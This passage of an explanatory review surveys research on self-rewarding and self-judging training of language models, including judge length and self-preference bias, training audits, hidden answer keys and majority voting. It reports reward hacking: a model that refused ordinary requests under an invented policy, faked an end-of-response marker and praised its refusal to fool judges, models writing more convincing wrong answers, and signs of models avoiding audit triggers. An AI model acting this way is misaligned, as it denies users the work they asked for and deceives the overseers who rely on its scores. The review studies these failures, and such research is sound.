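Liu and colleagues also cite their run against a random player, which made the model worse, as evidence that random rewards don't explain SPIRAL's gains. But a random opponent doesn't make the rewards random, because better moves still win more often. A closer control would keep the self-play games, the answer format and the amount of training the same, but toss a coin to decide which player gets the reward for winning. If test scores rose just as much, the model couldn't have learned its better reasoning from winning and losing.

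## Self-rewarding models scored by outside judges

Language games have rules that decide who wins, but most requests to a chatbot don't, so self-rewarding training relies on the model's own scores for its answers. Researchers often check the result by having a different model judge it. These outside judges often score the trained model higher, but part of the gain can come from longer answers, which judges tend to favor. In the worst case, a trained model earned high marks from two outside judges by refusing to answer and then praising its own refusal.

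### The 2024 experiment

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B in three rounds, but only the last two used self-rewarding. In round 1, the model learned from 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. It then graded its own answers to produce 3,964 preference pairs for round 2 and 6,942 for round 3.

Under the grading instructions, an answer earned one point each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, being useful, being clear and well organised in the style of an AI assistant, and showing expert knowledge tailored to the user. None of these five points explicitly required the answer to be correct.

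| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

GPT-4 was not used in training, so the win rate is a held-out check on the model's grades. But another outside model, Claude 2, did influence the result, because it was used to compare the versions saved during each round and help decide when to stop training.

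People also preferred the later rounds, by a margin that grew with each round. Three raters compared each round's answers to 50 prompts with those of a model trained only on the human-written answers, without knowing which model wrote which. However, the raters were the paper's own authors, and they might have recognised the later models by the length of their answers.

The model got slightly better at ranking answers, measured against human rankings that weren't used in training. But people had also written those answers, so the result doesn't show that the model got better at ranking its own.

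Scores did not improve on the tests with answer keys, which were the most independent. They fell on GSM8K and Natural Questions and stayed at about 69% on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Yuan and colleagues point out that the training prompts were largely unrelated to these tests. They also found smaller gains in maths and reasoning than in areas such as writing and role play, and concluded that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

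### Longer answers

A judge has a length bias if it prefers longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. If the model and GPT-4 both have this bias, longer answers will get higher scores from both. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length might explain part of their result.

AlpacaEval, the benchmark behind the win rates above, now also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) used it in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, where they repeated self-rewarding training on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Over three rounds, the ordinary win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, about the same gain as in the original experiment. The length-controlled rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell to 24.0% by the third,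 by which time the average answer had grown from 1,549 to 2,871 characters.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the ordinary win rate may show a "false improvement". Their model was a tenth the size of Yuan and colleagues', so we can't use the rerun to work out how much of the original gain came from answer length. But it shows that a gain of this size can almost disappear once the comparison adjusts for length.

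### What later variants changed

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the model's grades were reliable. A model trained with DPO has a second, implicit way of scoring an answer y,

β log [π(y)/π₀(y)]

which measures how much more probable training has made the answer. If training works as intended, the answers that the model grades highly should also be the ones that it has become more likely to write. On a Mistral-7B model that they had trained themselves, the two scores disagreed on about half of all pairs, as often as two coin tosses would. On RewardBench, an outside test of reward models, the same model's written judgments were right only about 50% of the time, after excluding ties. Self-rewarding training barely improved this model, with a length-controlled win rate of 10.7% both before and after.

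Their own variant, SCIR, trains the two scores to agree and uses only the pairs where they do. It also averages over several grading prompts and applies a length penalty. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, SCIR raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.1% to 35.0%, so longer answers alone don't explain the gain. GSM8K accuracy stayed at about 49%, which again suggests that the model learned to use its existing abilities better, or at least to give answers that GPT-4 rates higher.

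Another variant, Meta-Rewarding, has the model judge its own judgments as well as its answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes what the model judges. The model compares possible next steps in a maths solution, because it's easier to say which of two steps is better than to score a long solution. It learned to do this from judgments written by OpenAI's o1, so it did not develop its grading ability by itself.

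When a 72B model judged individual steps of its own solutions and trained on those preferences for three rounds, its average accuracy on six maths tests rose from 55.9% to 60.6%. With ordinary self-rewarding, it fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because about 80% of it came from two small competition tests, where the model answered eight more of the 70 questions correctly. On the four larger tests, the average gain was 1.3 points. The 7B model gained 2.6 points on those four tests, which is better evidence that judging individual steps helps.

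### Preference for one's own answers

A judge may also favour answers that it wrote itself. In self-rewarding training, the same model writes all the candidate answers, so any preference for its own work applies to each of them, though the judge could still favour the answer most typical of its style. Self-preference matters more when a model's answers compete with those of other models, as on a leaderboard.

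Choosing one's own answer isn't a bias if that answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate justified from unjustified choices by using an answer key or other models to decide which answer is better. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. Let L be the average probability that the judge chooses its own answer in those cases, and I the same probability when its own answer is worse. The overall bias is

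(1 − a) · I − a · (1 − L)

The first term is the share of comparisons in which the judge wrongly chose its own answer, and the second is the share in which it wrongly rejected its own answer. If a is 0.6, L is 0.8 and I is 0.45, the bias is 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.06. The net bias is small because the two kinds of error partly cancel out, even though the judge wrongly chose its own answer in 18% of all comparisons.

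Even those wrong choices may not come from self-preference, because a model that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses its own wrong answers 45% of the time and other models' wrong answers 40% of the time, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference.

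Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. On a set of maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 32.9% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers even more often. Some judges did favour themselves, however. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers.

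*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models compare their own answers to open-ended questions with others of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored the 20 models' answers, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders.

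Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer, whichever order the two answers appeared in, 74.1% of the time, 30.7 points above a baseline from pairs that excluded its own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19.3% of the time, 22.9 points below its baseline. Asking the strongly biased models to choose separately on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, reduced their bias by an average of 31.5%.

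The baseline used by Yang and colleagues doesn't seem to remove general preferences for style, although they argue that it does. It counts each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so it always equals half the share of pairs that the judge decides consistently, whatever style the judge scores higher. A model that rates bullet points highly and uses them in its own answers would still appear to favour itself.

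A judge might also favour models from its own family. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that reward models gave answers from their own family a bonus of about 0.1 standard deviations. But training against a reward model from the same family didn't make the unearned reward grow faster. A constant bonus distorts comparisons between families, but it cancels out when the same judge scores a model before and after training.

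### Refusals that fooled two judges

An outside judge is most useful if it can catch a model that exploits the judge used in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using separate, fixed judges rather than self-grading. They treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and had it score about 164,000 answers on a scale of 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores and used them as judges while training other models for up to 1,200 steps.

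Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges began by copying the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. The table shows how well some of the small judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b and what happened to the models that trained against them. An agreement score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is what chance would give.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Trained models' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
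|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell as training continued |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | fell as training continued |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | fell as training continued |
| 4B, copied reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, copied reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |

All five judges ended up giving very high scores to the models trained against them. A judge's agreement with the gold standard didn't predict whether gpt-oss-120b would give high scores to the models trained against it. The 4B judge had the lowest agreement, yet the models trained against it did far better than those trained against the 14B judges. Among the judges that didn't reason, larger ones delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it.

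When Liu and colleagues used the judges with copied reasoning, the gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. The scores alone would have looked like a success, but the sudden rise led the researchers to read the answers. They found that a Llama 3.1 8B model trained against the 4B judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the model replied that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The model used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples the researchers read.

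The trick also worked on the gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, even though its instructions already warned against such tricks. Adding rules aimed at this specific pattern didn't help. The small judges had probably copied the gold-standard judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, which would explain why the same trick worked on both. If so, gpt-oss-120b wasn't really a held-out judge.

GPT-4.1, which had no role in training, also overrated the refusing model. It judged the model on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark with different prompts, where the judge compares two answers instead of scoring one. The refusing model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), but only 39.1% on hard prompts, which are mostly technical.

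A second Llama model, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and 86.8%. The Llama model invented extra requirements for the user's request and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's, so it marked down the other answer for ignoring them.

Both judges that the trick worked on came from OpenAI. Gemini 2.5 is the benchmark's other default judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce. A judge from another company might have detected the trick, though judges from different model families share many errors. Qwen models trained the same way didn't reach similar scores on Arena-Hard, so the trick may also depend on the starting model. In this case, a person could spot the problem by reading a few answers.

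### Moral arguments judged by their author

In October 2026, Google DeepMind researchers De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet published *Consistency Is Not Validity*, which tested whether a model that learns to argue well also learns to judge well. The model's moral judgments became more consistent but not better. The researchers took 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both competing duties.

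A small Gemma 4 model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders. Arguments that won more comparisons earned more reward, and a pair counted as a tie if the model's preference changed with the order. The writer and the judge shared weights, so each training step changed both.

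| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Moral verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Reaches no consistent verdict when judging two arguments | 33.5% | 47.3% |

The model became less sensitive to the order of the options, but its sycophancy hardly changed. The sycophancy test presents a conflict from each person's point of view, and the model fails if it agrees with both of them. Accuracy on the fable test, which has a reference answer, fell by 3.1 points. None of these three measures uses a judge, so a judge's biases can't explain the pattern.

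The figures for accepting the user's framing are less certain because the model scored its own replies. Scores from a larger Gemma model that wasn't trained in the experiment also showed an increase, of 4.3 points. But the larger model flagged 54.3% of the original model's replies, compared with 5.2% under self-scoring, so only the direction of the change is reliable.

The last row of the table comes from 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments. On pairs that the judge could decide both before and after training, its agreement with human ratings stayed at about 82%. But after training, it failed to reach a consistent decision on almost half of all pairs, mostly because its choice changed with the order of the arguments. Training had therefore made the same model more consistent at giving moral verdicts but less consistent at comparing arguments. Because training treats inconsistent choices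 as ties, the reward also became less informative.

Much of what the model learned was style. It used "must" and "should" more often and gave fewer reasons beginning with "because". Its arguments also grew from 780 to 1,078 words on average, despite a penalty for length. The penalty compared each argument with the other seven in its group, so if all eight got longer together, none lost reward.

The gain in consistency didn't require training. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four chosen examples in the original model's prompt, its verdicts changed with the order only 2.1% of the time and its sycophancy fell to 26.8%. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases, far more often than the trained model.

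The experiment used one model size and ran each configuration only once. Two further runs, one with machine-written dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, produced similarly consistent and somewhat more sycophantic models, so the main pattern probably isn't due to chance. None of the runs used a fixed outside judge, so we can't tell whether the problem comes from self-judging or from rewarding good arguments in general. Nobody rated the trained model's arguments either, so an outside reader might find them better or worse than the model's own judge did.

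### Audits during training

An outside judge can also check some answers during training. Wang and colleagues tested such audits on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. These models trained against a fixed reward model rather than their own grades, but a developer could add the same kind of audit to self-rewarding training.

As the outside standard, Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of two stronger reward models. They put this outside score, g, and the training score, t, on the same scale and measured the share of the improvement that the outside score didn't support:

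1 − Δg/Δt

where Δ is the change since the start of training. If the training score rises by 2 points and the outside score by 1.2, the unsupported share is 0.4. Without audits, it ranged from 41% to 66% across four combinations of model and reward model. The outside score mostly levelled off instead of falling.

Models exploited the two reward models in different ways. One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and models trained against it made up facts about 97% to 100% of the nonexistent studies, novels, towns and other items in a test. The other gave higher scores to displays of care, and models trained against it did not answer 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions, often explaining how to look up the answer instead.

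In the audit experiments, a random share of answers received the outside score instead of the training score, minus a fine if the training score was much too generous. The reward for an audited answer was

g − F · max(0, t − g − τ)

where F sets the size of the fine and τ is the gap that the audit tolerates. Once the outside reward models feed into training, they are no longer a held-out check. Wang and colleagues therefore used two Gemma 4 models to compare the final answers with those from before training. The table gives the trained model's win rate.

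| Training | Answers audited | Size of fine (F) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | none | 66.6% |
| Rare audits, large fine | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Audits without a fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Frequent audits, small fine | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Audits of suspicious answers | about 8% | 20 | 73.1% |
| Length penalty, no audits | 0% | none | 60.4% |
| Lower score of two reward models, no audits | 0% | none | 61.4% |

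A 2% audit rate with a fine of 50 has the same expected penalty as a 20% audit rate with a fine of 5. With the expected penalty held constant, auditing ten times as often raised the win rate by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). One likely reason is that a rare, very large fine lets a few answers dominate an update. Frequent audits also bring more of the outside score into training, but the run without fines gained only 1.4 points, which suggests that the fines matter too.

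Rare audits also show why the outside score alone can mislead. They cut the unsupported share of the improvement from 41% to 20%, but the Gemma judges' scores showed almost no benefit. Because the model was now training partly on the outside score, the gap between the two scores could shrink without the answers improving.

Two common remedies did worse than running no audits. A length penalty produced very short answers, and using the lower score from two reward models of different families produced very long ones.

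Auditing suspicious answers, meaning those the training reward model scored much higher than a reward model from another family did, gave the highest win rate. But per audit, this was no more effective than choosing answers at random, and the number of audits was harder to control. The rule was set to audit 5% of answers, but the share rose to 8.2% as the two reward models disagreed more.

A model can also learn to avoid triggering a fixed audit rule. Wang and colleagues found 3.7% more answers than expected just below the threshold that triggered an audit, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if the model were learning to avoid audits.

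## Self-judged training audited with hidden answer keys

Outside judges can share the training judge's blind spots, as happened with the model that praised its own refusals. A hidden answer key avoids this problem for questions with one right answer.

The results of these audits depend on how the model grades itself. In the clearest experiment, a model that scored the answers it was shown learned to write more convincing wrong answers, but its accuracy did not improve. Models that treat their own most common answer as correct often improve, at first by almost as much as models trained with the answer key, but long training can reverse the gain.

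### The hidden-key audit

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged them without seeing the answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer an answer it had accepted over one it had rejected. To audit the result, Zhou checked the model's final answers to 1,319 new problems against the key.

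Averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between the two grew from 51 to 74 percentage points. (The 61-point gap mentioned earlier comes from an easier subset of 128 problems.) With five rounds instead of two, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy still didn't clearly change.

The acceptance rate depends on accuracy, a, and on two properties of the judge. The true-positive rate, T, is the share of right answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate, F, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Right answers make up a share a of the total and wrong ones 1 − a, so

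acceptance = a · T + (1 − a) · F

Before training, this gives

0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716

The second product is much larger than the first, so 72% of the answers the judge accepted before training were wrong. In the run for which Zhou gives both rates, training raised F to 0.906 and left T almost unchanged at 0.965.

To check that the judge hadn't just become more lenient, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original judge grade the trained model's answers. The frozen judge's false-positive rate on the 128-problem subset rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed were also shorter than before, which rules out a preference for longer answers as the explanation.

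A control run used the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. It raised accuracy by about 3 points and changed the gap by less than 1 point. Training on the judge's reward raised acceptance by 14 points and left accuracy flat, so the inflation came from the judge and not from DPO.

The control also shows how little the model could have gained, since even training with the true answers improved it very little. Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning by switching off its thinking mode and asking for only a final answer and a brief trace. The same model solves about 93% of these problems when it can reason through them. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether training can fool a judge, but not of whether self-judging can improve a model's maths.

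### How large the gap can get

Subtracting accuracy from both sides of the formula gives the judge–truth gap:

gap = (1 − a) · F − a · (1 − T)

F can't be more than 1, and the term after the minus sign can't be negative, so the gap can't exceed 1 − a. The gap can reach 80 points for a model that gets 20% of its answers right, but only 10 for one that gets 90% right. The limit is only arithmetic, so the interesting question is how close training comes to it. The table uses accuracy before training to set the limit, which assumes that accuracy doesn't fall.

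| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 |

The gap can be small even when the judge is poor at catching errors. When the 4B model could reason, its judge still accepted 54% of wrong maths answers after training, but the gap was small because there were few wrong answers to accept.

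Accuracy is also low whenever a task is hard for the model, even when reasoning isn't suppressed. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write programs with its reasoning on, and only about 30% passed hidden tests. The model accepted 44.5% of the programs that failed. The gap grew from 20 points to 59 without any training when the judge picked the program it rated highest out of 16 for each problem. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

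Inflation doesn't always occur, though. Zhou repeated the maths experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge. Acceptance rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% in three runs and showed no significant change in the other two. Accuracy stayed near 24% in all five. Acceptance also inflated less with Llama 3.1 8B than with Qwen, probably because Llama's judge was stricter to begin with and accepted only 13% of wrong answers.

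### Errors that fool other judges

If the wrong answers had exploited some quirk of Qwen3-4B, judges from other families should have rejected them. The table shows several judges' false-positive rates on the 4B model's wrong answers, all from one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
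| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Llama rejected many right answers, even though it looks like the most resistant judge. After training, it accepted right answers only 8 points more often than wrong ones, down from 27 points, so its verdicts were a poor indicator of correctness.

The panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone, accepting 65% of the wrong answers on average over three runs. Training had produced many of the wrong answers that all three judges accepted. In 117 of the 255 cases where all three newly accepted a wrong answer, none of them had accepted the answer from before training.

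Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why panels help less than their size suggests. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all the judges share and a part u of its own. If the parts are independent, the average of J judges has an error variance of

Var(c) + Var(u) / J

Adding judges shrinks their individual errors, u, but not their shared error, c. Disagreement between the judges measures only u, and no analysis of the scores alone can find c. If every judge overrates confident answers by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if confident answers really were one point better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as an answer key.

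By the same reasoning, a panel of J judges is equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. In an audit by Afrin and Shihab, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

That is still slightly better than one judge. In another of their tests, a small model wrote 32 answers to each GSM8K problem and the judges chose the best. A panel of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). But simply averaging the judges' scores picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly did better.

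The benefit can also disappear if the panel supplies the reward. When Zhou trained a model against the three-judge panel, the model's accuracy didn't change, but the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge that had no part in the reward accepted even more of them, 56% before training and 85% after.

### Committing to an answer first

Zhou repaired the judge by requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, which remained in view. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to solve the problem again and reject the answer if unsure. Hiding the model's answer altogether worked about as well, and on the full test set this blind judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

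A judge that solves a problem independently will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The judge that was only told to recompute had a false-positive rate ten times higher, so it can't have been solving the problems independently. Zhou concludes that seeing an answer anchors the judge to it.

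Some of the improvement could also come from giving the judge more room to reason. The standard judge could write at most 256 tokens and put its score before its explanation. The other judge committed to the right answer 97% of the time. It must have worked the problems out, because the same model gets only 20% to 30% right when its reasoning is suppressed.

Using blind solving as the training reward prevented the inflation. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. Even with this more reliable reward, the model's accuracy stayed flat in this experiment.

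The method also needs a judge that can solve the problem. On the programming task, committing first cut the gap from 38 points to 23 for an 8B judge, but widened it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method further requires answers that a program can match exactly, which excludes essays and most advice. Kenton and colleagues' debate training instead uses a critic that argues against the answer.

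### Where self-judging raised accuracy

On problems that are much easier to check than to solve, a judge can do well without finding its own solution. In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7. Finding (7 × 3) − 2 takes some searching, but a judge can check it with simple arithmetic.

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown with a frozen copy of the model as the judge. The judge saw the proposed solution without the surrounding commentary, which could have swayed its judgment. A program also checked every solution, but its results didn't affect the reward.

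The outcome depended on the judge's instructions. With each of the three less explicit prompts, the model eventually found ways to fool the judge, and the judge's reward increasingly exceeded the true one. With the most explicit prompt, performance improved by about 20%, as much as when the program itself supplied the reward. But Simonds and colleagues had repeatedly revised the prompt to reduce false positives, and counting those requires knowing which answers are wrong. The correct answers therefore influenced the judge's instructions, even though they were never used to calculate the reward.

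A model can improve even when its judge makes mistakes. On a set of simple integrals, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones, and the model kept improving. The judge can even be worse than the model at the task. GPT-4o scores 42% on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a contest in solving integrals. With GPT-4o as the judge, a version of Qwen improved from 50% to 67%.

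Simonds and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B write its own practice integrals, solve them and grade its solutions. Its score on the exam rose to 43%, which they report as an 8% improvement. The exam has only 20 problems, and the practice integrals seem to have been variants of them, so the gain may not extend to other integrals.

### Majority votes in place of a key

A judge that solves each problem blind uses its own answer as a substitute key. Majority voting derives the substitute key from many answers. The model answers the same problem repeatedly, and training rewards the attempts that match the most common answer. If 20 of 32 attempts give the answer 12, those 20 earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Persuasive writing doesn't raise the reward, because only the final answer counts.

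In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on three sets of maths problems and tested it on three others. The model's peak accuracy was about double its starting accuracy, whichever set it trained on. With two of the training sets, this matched training with the answer key. With the third and hardest, DAPO, it reached 75% of the final performance achieved by training with the key. Some Qwen models also improve under random rewards, so part of the early gain may not depend on the votes being right.

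On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training with the answer key kept producing slow gains. The model's reward jumped when its accuracy fell, because it had started to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes a reward that depends only on agreement, since an answer that never changes always wins the vote. The model also collapsed on one of the easier sets when trained for longer.

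Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding out 1% of DAPO was enough.
- They took the votes from the original model once, before training, and never updated them. This was stable and worked about as well as updating the votes.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which greatly delayed the collapse. Choosing problems by the size of the majority worked without any answer key.

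In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied why majority votes become less reliable. A majority vote scores every attempt correctly when the most common answer is right. Suppose instead that 10 out of 16 attempts share a wrong answer, 4 are right and 2 give other wrong answers. The vote rewards the 10 but not the 4, so it scores 14 attempts wrongly. The reward reinforces a mistake more strongly when more attempts share it.

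In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, Tan and colleagues added errors to a correct reward. With the total error held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. As training went on, the errors from majority voting shifted towards rewarding wrong answers.

They also compared several rewards on DAPO. The table gives the average score on six maths tests and the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

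| Reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Model judges its own answers | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Votes pooled from two models | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Self-judging halved the model's accuracy here, in contrast to the Countdown result. One likely reason is that checking the final answer to a competition problem is nearly as hard as solving the problem.

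The last column shows that the model trained with majority voting solved fewer different problems, even though its average accuracy rose. Voting seems to have made the model settle on answers it was already likely to give, including some wrong ones. Even training with the answer key raised the figure in that column by only 0.7 points.

Pooling the votes of two models that trained together recovered most of the loss. This is consistent with the failure of judge panels, because these models solve each problem themselves instead of grading an answer they have been shown. The method also weighted votes by the models' confidence and dropped some attempts from training. Removing either feature lowered the score, so the second model doesn't explain the whole recovery.

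### Models that write their own problems

The systems above mostly used problems written by people. In a problem-setter and solver loop, the model also writes the problems. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out that when one model sets, solves and checks the problems, the process is closer to a student planning their own lessons than to a zero-sum game, so the equilibrium guarantees from game theory don't apply. They argue that such a loop needs outside information to keep improving.

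Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a loop with no outside data at all. Two copies of one model train in turn, one writing maths problems and the other solving them. The solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If a share p of the answers match that label, the problem-setter's reward, before a penalty for repetitive problems, is

1 − 2 |p − ½|

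The problem-setter's reward is highest when half the solver's answers agree, so it learns to write problems at the edge of the solver's ability. The solver then trains on problems where three to seven of its ten answers matched the label.

Huang and colleagues checked the labels against answers from Gemini. They also tested a version in which one model played both roles. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base had an average maths score of 42.6.

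| Training steps | Two models: labels correct | Two models: maths score | One model: labels correct | One model: maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 30 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 45 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 60 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

The labels became worse over time. A separate check with GPT-4o showed the same trend, falling from 79% to 69% to 63% over the first three rounds of 15 steps. Neither check is a true answer key, because Gemini and GPT-4o can also be wrong, particularly on hard or badly worded problems.

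Some decline is built into the method, because the reward favours problems that split the solver's votes, where the majority answer is least reliable. The problems also got harder. The first-round solver got 59% of the first round's problems right but only 47% of the third round's, judged by GPT-4o's answers.

Surprisingly, the maths score kept rising until about half the labels were wrong. Bad labels don't fully explain the later decline. A 0.6B model peaked when 70.6% of its labels were right, and the 4B model peaked at 48.8%, so training doesn't fail at a fixed level of accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose variety or amplify its own biases.

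About a third of the improvement didn't require a trained problem-setter. In the main results, training on problems from an untrained one raised the maths score from 42.6 to 45.0, while the full method raised it to 49.9.

A model's labels can become more accurate during training, as they did over three rounds in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026). That system used some labelled data and then labelled problems from an existing collection, so no problem-setter was generating questions it couldn't answer.

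Other systems are designed to make the labels or the problems more reliable. *AERO* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes the solver's two most common answers and has the model solve the problem twice more, each time assuming that one of those answers is wrong. It keeps the problem only if the two new attempts agree. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the problem-setter is given a few examples written by people, and the solver trains on a mixture of human-written and machine-written problems.

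Open-ended tasks have no final answer to vote on. *J-Zero*, the system whose judge improved during training, learns from pairs of responses that it ranks itself. Its developers had Claude Opus 4.8 check those rankings in every round. Pairs that relied on the solver being better than the problem-setter were most useful early. As the tasks became harder, both roles struggled and the difference in quality shrank. Pairs that depended on solving a task in smaller parts became reliable only once the solver had improved.

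### Filtering problems or grounding the reward

A developer can add outside verification to a self-play loop by checking the problems before the model trains on them, or by basing the reward on correct answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) tested these two methods separately. In the experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote short Python programs and then predicted what they would print.

The filter ran each program twice and kept it only if it worked and gave the same output both times. The solver's reward came either from the real output or from agreement among its own 16 answers. The problem-setter got a higher reward for problems the solver got wrong, judged against either the real output or the output the problem-setter had claimed. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every valid program gives exactly one whole number. The table shows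 accuracy on new problems.

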